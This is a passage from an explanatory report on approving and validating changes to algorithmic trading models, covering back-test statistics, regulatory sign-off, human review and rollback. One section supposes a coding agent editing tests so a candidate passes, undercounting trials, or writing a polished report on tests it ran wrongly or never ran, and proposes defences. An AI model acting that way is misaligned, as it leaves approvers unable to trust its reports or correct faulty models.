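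More data lowers these figures. Over five years, the best of 100 useless variations has an average Sharpe ratio of about 1.1. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues warn against trying more than 45 variations of a strategy on five years of daily data, because the best of 45 useless variations should reach a Sharpe ratio of about 1. Yet *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) found that most analysts rarely report how many variations they tried, so readers of a back-test cannot tell skill from luck.

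The deflated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, introduced, corrects for this. It first calculates the hurdle, SR₀, that the best of N useless candidates would be expected to reach:

SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the candidates, γ is about 0.577 and e about 2.718. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds 1% of the time. For 100 candidates and one year of data, V is about 1 and the hurdle is 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68 = 2.53. The second step compares the measured ratio with the hurdle:

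DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1) / 4 × SR²)]

Here T is the number of returns, usually daily, and both SR and SR₀ are per day. The denominator adjusts for skewed returns and frequent extreme ones. Despite its name, the result is the probability that a strategy whose true Sharpe ratio equals the hurdle would have shown a lower Sharpe ratio than the candidate did. By convention, a result of 95% or higher passes.

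A candidate with a Sharpe ratio of 2.0 over one year and normally distributed returns has a deflated Sharpe ratio of 98% if it was the only one the team tried, because the hurdle is then zero. If it was the best of 100, the deflated ratio is 30%. The track record is the same in both cases, so an approver can't interpret it without knowing how many candidates the team tried.

Gencay had a language model search for strategies in US shares. The best of 102 trials had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69, above the hurdle of 1.21, but it narrowly failed because its deflated Sharpe ratio was 86%. On data from four later years, its Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18. In *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026), the best of 901 policies for trading PepsiCo shares against Coca-Cola's had a Sharpe ratio of only 0.28 and a deflated Sharpe ratio of 42%.

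The number of trials is itself debatable. A hundred versions of one model with slightly different settings make nearly the same trades, so they provide far fewer than 100 independent chances of a lucky result. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) therefore uses an estimated number of independent trials. This is reasonable, but developers have an incentive to estimate low, so the approver should see both the raw count and the estimate. The count can also be too high. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) counted 545 trials, many of which didn't measure a Sharpe ratio, against 139 test days. The resulting hurdle was a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4.1 annualized, which almost no real strategy could clear, so failing it is little evidence about skill. In five repeated searches, Gencay's agent found similar strategies that all made money on later data, but none of them passed.

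The same selection bias affects forecast errors, because the best of 100 equally good candidates will seem to beat the live version by about 2.5 standard errors. A team can avoid most of this bias by naming its candidate in advance. If the fund always refits a and b on 104 weeks with the same code, it has one candidate, and selection adds no bias. If it tries six training periods and picks the best, it has six candidates, and the approver needs the results of all six.

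### Testing the controls

FMSB advises firms to test the controls inside and outside a model as well as the model's accuracy. It also argues that strong controls justify lighter validation. The advice is good even if one rejects that argument, because accuracy tests mostly use clean data and the worst trading errors often start with a broken input.

Suppose a supplier starts sending hourly returns in percent, so a rise of 0.5% arrives as 0.5 instead of 0.005 and the model reads it as 50%. Positions in most of the 500 shares go to the €200,000 cap, and the total position approaches €100 million. The limits on single orders don't stop this. A check that rejects hourly returns above 30% would stop only just over half of the errors, because a move of 0.2% arrives as 20% and passes. The exposure limit of €15 million should stop the rest, but someone has to feed the wrong numbers into a test system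 to find out whether it does.

The simplest tests check pre-trade controls at their limits. In a test environment, which Article 7 of RTS 6 requires firms to keep separate from live trading, a tester sends one order for €49,999 and another for €50,001. A third is priced 3.1% away from the last trade, and a fourth arrives when no last price exists. ESMA expects firms to test these controls before deployment, after major changes to an algorithm that governs them, after any event that suggests they failed, and after a market change that could make them ineffective. It considers it good practice to test them after every recalibration.

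Retraining can weaken a limit even if the limit itself doesn't change. If a candidate's normal positions are half as large as before, an exposure limit that was twice the normal position is now four times the normal position. The approver should therefore see how often each control would have blocked orders from the candidate and from the live version in the same replay. A limit that never triggers, even in the stress scenarios, may be too loose.

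### When a machine writes the report

A coding agent, a language-model program that writes and runs code, can train a candidate, test it and write the supporting report. Human developers have the same conflict of interest when they report on their own work, but an agent can search through candidates much faster. Gencay points out that an agent that proposes and refines strategies in a loop runs dozens of back-tests before its operator sees any results. If the agent also writes the report, the approver relies on it for an accurate count of those trials.

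The count should come from a log that the agent can't edit. In Gencay's system, a single program evaluated every strategy and automatically recorded each trial. The agent could build strategies only from approved inputs, which excluded future prices. He argues that telling the model in a prompt to avoid such data is a weak safeguard if the model can still access it. Gencay was evaluating his own system, but the case for these controls doesn't depend on his results. The fund should also keep the agent from accessing the test code and the held-back data, since an agent told to produce a passing candidate could otherwise change the test.

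Errors also become harder to notice. If the agent misunderstands the imbalance field when it writes the training code, it will probably misunderstand it again in the test code and the report. All three will then agree, which an approver can mistake for confirmation. Approvers can often spot a careless human analysis because it reads badly, but a language model can write a clear and complete report on a test that it ran incorrectly or never ran.

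For these reasons, someone should recompute the key results from the raw data, using code that the agent did not write. For the 500-share fund, these are the forecast error on held-back data, the change in positions, the trading costs and the largest position under stress. Recomputing them for a linear model takes a few dozen lines of code. Another language model could help, but it should work from the raw data without seeing the agent's report, and it may still share the agent's misunderstandings.

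Yin and colleagues recomputed the results of 15 strategies in five back-testing programs, using the same data and trading costs. Without costs, all five programs gave identical results. With costs, the results differed by at most 0.75 percentage points for 12 strategies and by up to 3.71% for those that traded most. The choice of program never turned a positive Sharpe ratio negative.

The five programs agreed so well only after the researchers had corrected or excluded faulty ones. By default, one widely used library, Backtrader, divided the user's commission rate by 100, and the resulting profit curve looked plausible. Another program, NautilusTrader, processed only 62 of 1,258 trading days and stopped without an error message. For the 500-share fund, Backtrader's default would turn a cost of 3 basis points into 0.03 basis points and make many losing trades look profitable. An agent that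 accepted the default would report those false profits in an orderly way, and repeating its run would give the same wrong answer.

### A decision summary

The approver should be able to find the main facts on one page, with the full test results attached. The example below is set some months after the sample standing approval expired, when version 14 is live again. The figures are illustrative.

| Item | Version 15 of the 500-share model |
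|---|---|
| Decision sought | Trade version 15 at 10% of normal size from 14 to 27 September 2027. Version 14 trades the other 90%. Full size needs a second signature. |
| Reason | Forecast errors have exceeded their limit since August. The data feeds are sound. Over the past year, shares have rebounded less after hourly falls. |
| Differences | a moves from −0.05 to −0.03, and b rises by 4%. Code, settings and suppliers stay the same. Before the trading threshold and cap, positions have a correlation of 0.97 with version 14's. The average total position falls from €9.2 million to €7.1 million. |
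| Candidates tried | Three, with training periods of 52, 104 and 156 weeks. The team chose 104 weeks before it saw any results. |
| Results on unseen data | Over 12 weeks and 240,000 forecasts, the mean squared error is 0.9 lower than version 14's, out of about 2,500, with a standard error of 0.4. Profit after costs shows no measurable difference. |
| Shadow run | Ten trading days and 40,000 forecasts. All but eight match a later replay. The eight differ because one price arrived late. |
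| Stress and controls | If every share falls 5% in an hour, the model seeks €75 million of long positions, and the exposure limit holds it to €15 million. All boundary tests pass. |
| Known weaknesses | The forecast improvement is small and could be luck. The model still buys into a falling market. Nobody has measured the market's reaction to its orders. |
| Limits | During the trial: €1.5 million of long and short positions together, and a loss of €30,000 over five trading days. At full size: €15 million and €300,000. |
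| Rollback version | Version 14, which the team restarted successfully in the test environment on 10 September. |
| Source of the evidence | A coding agent ran the tests and drafted the report. A validator recomputed the forecast errors, positions and costs from raw prices with separate code, and the results agree to within 0.1%. |
| Decision | Approve, reject or ask for more evidence. Name, role, signature, date and time. |

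## Who approves, and how well human review works

The decision summary ends with a space for a name, and it isn't obvious whose name belongs there. The people who know a candidate best have usually built it, and they want to see it trade. Most firms therefore divide the work. In the 500-share fund, the roles for version 15 might look like this:

| Role | Task |
|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the candidate, freezes it and writes down its known weaknesses |
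| Model owner | Runs the desk that trades on the model and answers for its results |
| Independent validator | Repeats the training run, recomputes the main results and reports whether the model works as intended |
| Risk staff | Set the position and loss limits and check that the controls enforce them |
| Compliance staff | Ask whether the new version's orders could look like market manipulation |
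| Approver | Reads the evidence and signs or refuses |

UK banks must collect several approvals before the final one. Under the PRA's *Algorithm approval process*, each algorithm needs owners who are accountable for its use and performance. The trading desk, risk management and the other control functions must each sign off the risks that concern them, in both normal and severe but plausible conditions. Under the PRA's *Testing and deployment*, a competent team that took no part in developing the code should test it.

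FMSB asks more of validators, who should have no part in developing or using the model and no stake in whether it passes. This rules out the model owner as well as the developer. Validators should also know how such models work in financial markets, but few people are both independent and knowledgeable. FMSB lets a firm split the validation between groups, so a statistician from another team could check the fund's forecasts while a trader from another desk checks how the fund would trade on them. Each might assume the other has checked trading costs, so one of them should be responsible for the overall conclusion.

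Article 2 of RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have only a general understanding of how the algorithms operate. ESMA infers from this that the algorithms should be explainable. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), which covered ten firms, found that compliance staff at some firms seriously challenged developers before release, while others knew too little about the algorithms to do so.

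### The named person in RTS 6

Under Article 5(2) of the European Commission's regulation, "a person designated by the senior management of the investment firm shall authorise" any deployment or substantial update. Under Article 11, a material change to the live trading environment must follow "a review of that change by a person designated by senior management". The review's depth must be "proportionate to the magnitude of the proposed change".

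The same person can do both jobs, and neither article requires that person to be independent of the desk, so senior management could designate the head of the desk that profits from the model. Article 1 requires firms to separate trading desks from risk control and compliance, but its stated purpose is to stop anyone concealing unauthorised trading. A firm can probably meet the literal requirements of RTS 6 with an approver whom FMSB would not accept even as a validator.

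The duty to authorise is narrower than the duty to review. Article 5(6) limits authorisation to algorithms that lead to order execution, while Article 11, which covers review, has no such limit. If the 500-share model only produced a list of trades and people placed every order by hand, the fund would not need an Article 5 signature for an update.

A firm can automate nearly everything around these two decisions. Software can retrain the model, run the tests, measure the difference from the live version and reject a candidate that fails. It can also release changes that are too small to be material, under a standing approval, but it can't approve a material change. If a manager used a script to add their signature whenever all the tests passed, the record would contain a name, but nobody would have done the review that Article 11 requires.

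The FCA found that some firms go much further than the rule and require a senior manager, whom the FCA holds individually accountable, to approve every change, whether material or not. The FCA lists this as good practice, and it may suit a firm with a few changes a month. At a firm that recalibrates nightly, the senior manager would end up approving changes without properly reviewing them. It seems more useful to look back through changes that staff classified as immaterial, as the FCA says some firms do, to find any that should have gone for approval. The PRA (2018) expects a bank's management body to understand the bank's algorithmic trading and to identify which senior manager is responsible for it.

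### FINRA on supervising development

US brokers have no equivalent of Article 5(2). FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-09* (2015) instead suggests practices for firms to consider, mostly based on problems that FINRA staff found in examinations and investigations. These include tracking new code and material changes to existing code, having people other than the developers do the testing, reviewing the test results, and using approval steps that fit the scope of the change. The notice also suggests a committee on the risks of algorithmic trading, with members from outside the trading desk. Following these practices is neither necessary nor sufficient for a broker to meet its supervisory duties.

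Since January 2017, a binding FINRA rule has required anyone primarily responsible for the design, development or "significant modification" of an algorithmic trading strategy in shares to pass an exam and register as a securities trader. The rule also applies to anyone who supervises that work day to day. According to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 16-21*, the aim is for at least one registered person to understand both the intended strategy and its technical implementation well enough to judge whether the result meets business and regulatory goals. A junior developer on a team would normally not have to register.

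FINRA's definition of a significant modification fits machine learning badly. It generally covers a change to the code that affects the strategy's logic and functioning, and generally excludes a change of data feed. Retraining the 500-share model until it bets against falling shares changes no code. Read literally, the definition would let an unregistered engineer at a broker make that change, although someone registered would still have to monitor the results. When deciding whose changes need a registered supervisor, a US broker could instead use ESMA's list of change types, which includes both retraining and changes of data feed.

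### The argument for a human approver

Rules of this kind assume that a person who looks at a candidate will stop some of the bad ones. The assumption rests on five premises:

1. The reviewer sees the relevant facts.
2. The reviewer understands them.
3. The reviewer has enough time.
4. The reviewer can refuse.
5. The reviewer gains nothing from saying yes.

All five are fairly easy to satisfy for a formula with two weights. Suppose the fund replaces the formula with a neural network that has 40 inputs and two million weights, and retrains it every quarter. The approver can open the file of weights but will learn nothing from it.

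The approver needs to know how the network will trade, but sees only how it behaves in the situations that someone chose to replay. If each of the network's 40 inputs could only be high or low, there would be 2⁴⁰ combinations, about 1.1 trillion. A year of replayed forecasts covers at most a million of them, or about one in a million. Most of the missing combinations will never occur, so a replay can still be good evidence about ordinary markets. It is much weaker evidence about a crisis, which tends to produce combinations that nobody has seen.

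An approver can also understand a model partially. From a good replay, an approver can learn that the candidate buys after sharp falls unless few orders are waiting, without knowing which weights produce this behaviour. But that describes only the cases in the replay, whereas in the linear formula a negative *a* guarantees that a larger fall will raise the forecast, other things equal. FMSB suggests giving validators access to the source code. For a neural network, the code shows how the developers trained it but not what it learned.

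Readable weights may help less than people expect, though. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran experiments with 3,800 people, who used a model's predictions to estimate the prices of New York flats. Some saw the model's simple formula with its weights, and others saw only its predictions. Those who saw the weights were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, perhaps because they had more information to process. The participants were not experts, but the result suggests that an approver who can read the formula may still miss its errors.

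Review time depends mostly on the number of candidate models. Reviewing four retrained networks a year, at two days each, takes eight days. At the same rate, a bank with ten desks that each retrain one model weekly would have 520 candidates a year and need almost five full-time reviewers.

On paper, most firms give reviewers the right to refuse a change, but that right has little legal support. RTS 6 requires risk and compliance staff to have enough authority to challenge traders when trading becomes disorderly or looks like market abuse. That requirement does not cover a validator who simply thinks the model is bad. In the United States, the 2011 guidance dealt in detail with reporting lines, pay and explicit authority to challenge developers, but according to Orrick the 2026 guidance no longer does.

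Rejecting a change is harder when the system is a neural network. A reviewer can point to the faulty line in ordinary code, but with a network may have only 20 odd-looking trades and a sense that something is wrong. The developer can reply that the network has found a pattern people can't see, and will sometimes be right. The firm should decide beforehand whether the reviewer has to prove the change is bad or the developer has to prove it is good. The sensible choice is the developer, because the live version is already running and its behaviour is better known.

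An approver's pay can give them a reason to release a model that would lose the fund money on average, and this hardly depends on the type of model. Suppose a candidate model is equally likely to add €1 million to the year's profit or to lose €1.5 million. The fund would lose €250,000 on average by releasing it, but a desk head who receives 5% of any extra profit and bears none of the losses would gain €25,000 on average.

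### Experiments on people checking machines

Much of the best evidence on human review comes from medicine, because researchers can give doctors a wrong answer and compare their decisions with a known diagnosis. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other available evidence contradicts it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers made the suggestions wrong for 12 of the 40 scans in the main set.

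| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced group still gave the wrong grade more often than the right one when the suggestion was wrong. That group had only five members, so its exact error rate is uncertain.

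Training does not seem to stop people from relying too much on automated advice either. In a small 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI critically. Half received sound advice from a language model, and half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average scores of 85% with the sound advice and 73% with the faulty advice.

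A high volume of requests causes a different failure. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues studied how 112 primary-care clinicians responded to automatic reminders in patient records (*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, 2017). They found that the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit. The study was observational, so busier visits may have differed in other ways. Tired clinicians ignored reminders because that was the quickest response, and a tired approver may sign for the same reason.

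The rarity of bad candidates may matter even more at an approval gate. For their 2013 paper *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 scans with cancer and 50 without into the normal workflow of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is very rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Radiologists who saw the same scans in a session where half showed cancer missed only 12%. An approver whose last 50 candidates were all fine is in a similar position to the clinic's radiologists.

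### How far this applies to trading firms

These results apply only partly here. A radiologist judges a scan alone and in minutes, whereas the approver of version 15 can take days, ask for another test and call the developer, which should reduce careless acceptance. The approver also doesn't choose between a machine's answer and a visible alternative. The closest equivalent to the AI suggestion is a validation report that ends with "pass", or a page of green ticks from the test software.

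In other respects an approver is worse off than a radiologist. A radiologist can learn from a later biopsy whether a reading was correct, but an approver may never find out whether a decision was, because a bad model can make money for months and a good one can lose it. With so little feedback, approvers have few chances to improve. Finance professionals are probably also subject to the bias that affects experienced doctors, but the size of the effect in their work is unknown.

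No published experiment seems to have measured how often approvers at trading firms catch a faulty model. The FCA's review comes closest to direct observation. Its staff read self-assessments, validation reports and supporting documents, requested data and met the ten firms. They learned whether firms had approval procedures, but didn't test whether the people following them could tell a good model from a bad one. FINRA's notice also draws on real firms, but mainly those where its staff had found problems.

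### Making review better

The most reliable improvement is probably to send the approver fewer candidates. A firm can do this by raising the materiality threshold where the evidence supports it, covering small recalibrations with a standing approval, and letting software reject obvious failures. Bundling unrelated changes is a bad way to shorten the queue. If one candidate contains a good retraining and a doubtful new trading threshold, the approver has to accept or reject both, and will find it hard to tell which one caused the difference in the replay.

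Written reasons help most if the approver writes them before seeing anyone else's conclusion. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways to make people think before accepting an AI's advice, such as asking for their own decision first. In their experiment with 199 people, these methods reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the advice did, but participants liked the most effective methods least. At the fund, the approver could review the 20 largest disagreements between versions 14 and 15 and write down when version 15 is likely to lose the most money, all before seeing the validator's verdict. An approver who still can't answer that after reading all the evidence has a good reason to refuse.

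A second reviewer adds less than they would if the two reviewers' misses were independent, because some faults are harder for both to see. If each reviewer catches 70% of faults and their misses are independent, together they catch 1 − 0.3² = 91%. Suppose instead that half the faults are easy, with a 95% chance that a given reviewer notices each one, and half are subtle, with a 45% chance. Each reviewer still catches 70% on average, but the pair catches only 1 − (0.05² + 0.55²) / 2, or about 85%. They catch even fewer if the second reviewer sees the first one's signature and relaxes. A second reviewer with different knowledge helps more than one with the same knowledge, and each reviewer should have a question to answer alone.

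The approver's bonus should not depend on the desk's profit or on how many candidates go live. However, an approver who is blamed for every bad release but loses nothing by refusing may reject too many candidates. Reviewing refusals as well as approvals would counter this, for instance by keeping some rejected candidates in a shadow run to check their forecasts.

### Planted faults

A firm can measure how well its reviewers catch faults by adding deliberately faulty candidates to the review queue. Airports test screeners similarly, by projecting images of guns onto X-rays of real luggage. Someone outside the approval chain would take a sound candidate and add a realistic fault, such as an input that contains future prices, trading costs a hundred times too low, or positions that reverse only when volatility is high. The release system must block these candidates even if the approver signs,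 and whoever added the fault should reveal it immediately after the review.

Suppose the approvers catch 14 of 20 planted faults, or 70%. With so few faults, the true rate could be quite different. A standard adjustment for small samples adds about 1.92 catches and 1.92 misses before calculating the 95% interval:

adjusted rate = (14 + 1.92) / (20 + 3.84) = 0.668

standard error = √(0.668 × 0.332 / 23.84) = 0.0965

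interval = 0.668 ± 1.96 × 0.0965 = 0.48 to 0.86

The reviewers may be catching anywhere from slightly under half of faults to six in seven. If they catch 17 of 20 the next year, the improvement could easily be luck. Estimating their catch rate to within about ten percentage points either way would take around 80 faults. Even if they caught all 20, their true miss rate could be as high as about 14%.

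The bank with 520 candidates a year could plant 20 faults and keep them below 4% of the queue. The 500-share fund has only four real candidates a year, so it would need five years to plant 20 faults even if half of what the approver saw was fake. It could instead hold a one-day exercise with 20 old candidates, half of them faulty. The breast-screening result suggests that reviewers would do better that day than in normal work, because they would expect to find faults, but the exercise would still help show which kinds of fault they miss.

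Planted faults test reviewers only on the kinds of mistake the organiser thought of. The firm also has to count how often reviewers reject sound candidates, since someone who rejects everything will catch all 20 planted faults. It should avoid punishing individuals for a miss, because that would teach them to reject everything.

### A high approval rate

A reviewer's approval rate is easy to obtain, but it doesn't show how well the reviewer catches bad candidates. Suppose 200 candidates reach an approver in a year and 10 are bad. A careful approver who rejects nine of the bad ones and four good ones approves 187, or 93.5%. An approver who rejects 13 candidates at random has the same approval rate but stops, on average, fewer than one of the bad ones.

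The approval rate also depends on how candidates are screened before they reach the approver. If developers know that the approver asks hard questions, they will withdraw weak candidates or never submit them, and the approval rate will rise because the review is working. The automatic rule in Dutta's crypto study rejected most candidates, but every scheduled candidate went to the test without earlier screening. A firm whose validators had already removed most of the failures would approve a much larger share without being any less strict.

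Review time, requests for more tests and conditions attached to approvals are better evidence of careful review than the approval rate. An approver who signs 200 neural networks in a median time of two minutes, without ever asking for another test or attaching a condition, is probably not reviewing them. One who approves nearly everything but often sends candidates back with questions, or cuts their initial position limits, may be doing the job well.

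## Urgent changes, rollback and the cost of waiting

Careful review takes days, and markets move in the meantime. If the live version no longer fits the market, the firm may lose money every day that a better version waits for approval. This is the main practical objection to approval gates, and how serious it is depends on a few quantities that a firm can estimate at least roughly.

### When a review is worth the wait

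In a simple model, review pays when:

chance of a bad change × share that review catches × loss avoided > daily cost of delay × days waited

The loss avoided is what a bad version would lose before monitoring or trading limits stopped it. Suppose 2% of candidates are bad, review catches half of them, and catching one avoids a loss of $10 million. A review then saves 0.02 × 0.5 × $10 million = $100,000 on average. If a day of delay costs $20,000, review breaks even at five days. These figures are invented, as are those in the table, which keeps the 2% and the 50% but varies the rest.

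| Firm | Loss avoided | Average saving | Cost of delay per day | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | $10 million | $100,000 | $20,000 | 5 days |
| Fast market maker | $4 million | $40,000 | $200,000 | 0.2 days |
| 500-share fund | €1.2 million | €12,000 | €600 | 20 days |

A market maker continuously posts prices at which others can buy or sell. Delay is expensive because faster traders profit from outdated prices, but mistakes also show up quickly, which limits the loss. This market maker has about an hour and a half to review a change. That is only enough time for automated tests and for a person to read a page of results, so it would need standing approvals for routine recalibrations.

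The fund is in the opposite position. The bad version in the earlier example loses €1.2 million before its results look clearly wrong, whereas waiting costs little. The daily results of versions 14 and 15 would typically differ by only about €19,000. If version 15 is better, with an information ratio of 0.5, it gains about €600 a day on average, so the fund can afford a four-week review.

The 2% is a guess, but it is in the range of reported incident rates. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, an FCA review found that 1.6% of technology changes, and 3.8% of major changes, caused an incident in 2019. At 3.8%, the break-even point in the first example rises to 9.5 days. However, these rates cover all kinds of IT changes at financial firms, and a retrained model that loses money without anyone noticing might never be counted as an incident.

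The break-even length is the longest review worth having, but a shorter review can save more overall. Suppose that review in the first example catches 30% of bad candidates after one day, 42% after two, 47% after three and 50% after five. The second day costs $20,000 and saves another $24,000. The third also costs $20,000 but saves only $10,000, so the firm should stop after two days.

The model also assumes that the candidate's advantage lasts. If the advantage halves every h days, the cost of waiting t days is:

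daily cost at the start × (h / ln 2) × (1 − 0.5^(t/h))

A signal that fades quickly is not always a reason to hurry. With a half-life of ten days, the first example breaks even after just over six days instead of five. With a half-life of three days, the candidate could never earn more than about $87,000 in total. If a 1% chance of losing $10 million remained after review, the expected loss would be $100,000, so the firm should drop the candidate.

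Retraining also doesn't always improve a model, so waiting may cost nothing. And a firm that could not survive the $10 million loss should accept more delay than a calculation based on averages would justify.

### Trading while the candidate waits

The cost of delay also depends on what the firm does in the meantime. Suppose the fund's live version loses €12,000 a day, the candidate would earn €3,000 a day, and a simpler model that forecasts from order imbalance alone would earn €1,000 a day. Each day of delay then costs €15,000 if the firm keeps the live version running, or €2,000 if it switches to the simpler model.

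| Choice | Cost of delay per day | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep trading | €15,000 | The losses continue |
| Halve all positions | €9,000 | Half the losses continue |
| Use the simpler model | €2,000 | It needs its own approval beforehand |
| Stop | €3,000 | Closing €9.2 million of positions costs about €2,800 |

If the fund keeps trading during a review that saves €12,000, the cost of waiting reaches that amount in less than a day. Stopping trading extends this to about three days, even after including the cost of closing the fund's positions. Much of the apparent urgency comes from assuming that the old version has to keep trading at full size.

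The fund won't know these figures precisely. If forecast errors have risen and the data feeds are sound, halving the positions is a reasonable compromise while people investigate. Switching to the simpler model is a bigger step and a material change, because its positions have a correlation of only about 0.77 with the live version's under the earlier assumptions about the two inputs.

### Cutting exposure without approval

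One possible rule lets staff and automatic controls reduce exposure without approval but requires approval for any increase. The argument for it is that an unnecessary reduction costs less than an unnecessary increase. Halving the fund's positions costs about €1,400 in trading, the same again to rebuild them, and some lost profit, while doubling them could cost far more.

RTS 6, a European Commission regulation, already lets a trading system stop without human approval but requires a person to restart it. Under Article 15, the system must switch itself off after a set number of repeated executions, and only a designated staff member may switch it back on. A firm may send an order its controls have blocked only temporarily, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances, with verification from risk management and authorisation from a designated person.

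The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a reduction. Closing only the fund's long positions makes its total position smaller but leaves it betting on a market fall. Staff who cut positions after every bad day would also replace a tested policy with their own judgement. If many funds cut similar portfolios at once, they can increase the losses they are trying to avoid, as probably happened in August 2007.

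A crude version of the rule can fail badly for a market maker. Suppose it has bought €40 million of shares from clients and sold €40 million of index futures as a hedge. The futures lose money, and an automatic control closes them. Total positions fall from €80 million to €40 million, but a 2% market fall would now cost the firm €800,000 instead of roughly nothing. A kill switch can have a similar effect if it cancels a hedging order just after a client's trade has gone through.

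Withdrawal can also harm other traders. With fewer orders waiting, each sale moves the price further, and other market makers may respond by leaving too. ESMA points out that MiFID II requires market makers to have systems that let them fulfil their agreements with trading venues at all times. Article 14 of RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions, and to be able to manage its open orders and positions by other means. UK market makers should recheck their withdrawal plans in the first half of 2027, when A&O Shearman expects the FCA's final policy on revoking RTS 8, the standard on market-making agreements.

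The rule is still good if the firm measures reduction by the whole portfolio's net risk. A fund can shrink all its positions in proportion. A market maker can first quote smaller sizes and wider spreads, as far as its agreement allows, and keep its hedging algorithm running. It should pull all its orders at once only when continued trading would do more harm than withdrawal, for example when an algorithm is stuck in a loop. In either case, returning to full size should need approval.

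A trader may press the kill switch without asking, because using an approved control does not change the system. Raising the loss limit that triggers the switch changes when the control acts, which is a change to the system, so the trader should not be able to do it.

### Releasing a change before validation

Sometimes the model itself needs to change quickly. In Example 6 of FMSB's *Application of a model risk management framework to electronic trading algorithms*, a country unexpectedly removes its capital controls, which are limits on moving money across its borders. Its currency used to trade thinly, with sharp price swings, but now trades in much larger volumes without those swings. The hypothetical Firm C speeds up a change to its pricing model to improve risk management and client service.

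Firm C's model has high inherent risk because it is complex and the firm has a large market share, but the firm puts it in a low risk tier because its controls are effective. The firm expects the change to affect neither the inherent risk nor the controls, though the change comes close to the firm's own threshold for revalidation. A person designated by senior management reviews the change and concludes that waiting for more validation could do significant harm. Firm C then releases the change, includes it in the next periodic revalidation and monitors the model more closely until then.

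FMSB approves of this because market conditions required a quick response and reviewers checked that the change would not cause serious harm or weaken the controls.

The quick release is reasonable, but letting validation wait until the next periodic revalidation seems too lenient. If Firm C revalidates once a year, the changed model could trade for months after the urgency has passed. The firm also has less evidence than usual, because data from before the reform is of little use for judging the new market. It could instead quote in smaller sizes and give its validators ten trading days to finish. The designated person should also record what each day of waiting would cost, which FMSB's example does not mention.

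FMSB makes late validation subject to legal rules on material changes, including those in RTS 6. Spot currency trades fall outside MiFID II and therefore outside RTS 6, but many currency derivatives are covered. If Firm C's model prices those and the change is material, the usual review and authorisation must still come before release. Three other duties also remain:

- The firm must test the updated algorithm with the trading venue's systems before release.
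- The firm must have procedures for telling the traders in charge, compliance and risk management about changes in how its systems function.
- The firm must record when it made the change, who made it, who approved it and what changed.

None of these duties has an exception for urgency. Firm C's review probably satisfies Article 11, but the example doesn't mention a test with the venue. Under RTS 6, urgency may justify a shorter review and later independent validation, but it doesn't justify release without prior review, testing or authorisation.

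### Keeping the urgent route rare

Developers will want to use the urgent route if it is faster and requires less evidence. The FCA found that 1.5% of emergency changes caused an incident, slightly below the overall rate, so its figures don't clearly show that urgent changes are riskier. According to Pinsent Masons, the FCA thought the lower rate might reflect greater awareness of risk. Emergency changes may also have been smaller, so the figure is weak evidence that skipping checks is safe.

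Fintech and Digital Assets' *Implementing Technology Change* (2021) reports that, in the same review, firms relying on outdated, heavily patched technology made more emergency changes, and those changes were more likely to fail. The FCA's *Implementing technology change* also found that firms still relied heavily on manual testing, and suggested that more repeatable processes could reduce the work. A firm with many urgent requests should therefore check whether its ordinary change process is needlessly slow.

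A few rules would help to keep the urgent route for real emergencies:

- Only an outside event qualifies, such as a new law or a change at an exchange. A missed deadline or a bad month does not.
- The approver records the estimated cost of waiting and names each check that the firm is postponing.
- The approval lasts ten trading days. If the validators have not finished by then, the firm cuts the new version to a quarter of its normal size.
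- The firm keeps measuring later changes against the last fully validated version, not against the urgent one.
- Senior management sees the number of urgent changes every quarter, with the reason for each.

When the approval expires, the firm reduces its trading size but does not automatically restore the old version, because a rollback can also cause losses.

### Why a rollback is also a change

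Rolling back to a previously approved version can still be risky, because that approval relied on tests in an earlier market, with earlier data and different positions. A rollback may alter how an algorithm behaves, so it fits ESMA's definition of a material change.

Knight Capital, a US broker, made a trading failure worse by undoing a software change. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the event in findings that Knight neither admitted nor denied. On 1 August 2012, seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market had new code, and the eighth had only the old code. Some incoming orders carried a flag that the new code used for a new service. In the old code, the same flag activated a disused function, which kept sending orders to the market after the incoming order had been filled.

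While looking for the cause, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This restored the old code, but incoming orders still had the new format, so they activated the old function on those servers too. In about 45 minutes, Knight built up about $3.5 billion of long positions and $3.15 billion of short ones, and it eventually lost more than $460 million.

A trading model can fail in the same way. If the 500-share fund has changed its imbalance supplier since it approved version 14, the restored version will apply its old weight b to a different measure. The market may also have changed: if the fund replaced version 14 because shares had stopped rebounding, going back restores a strategy that no longer works.

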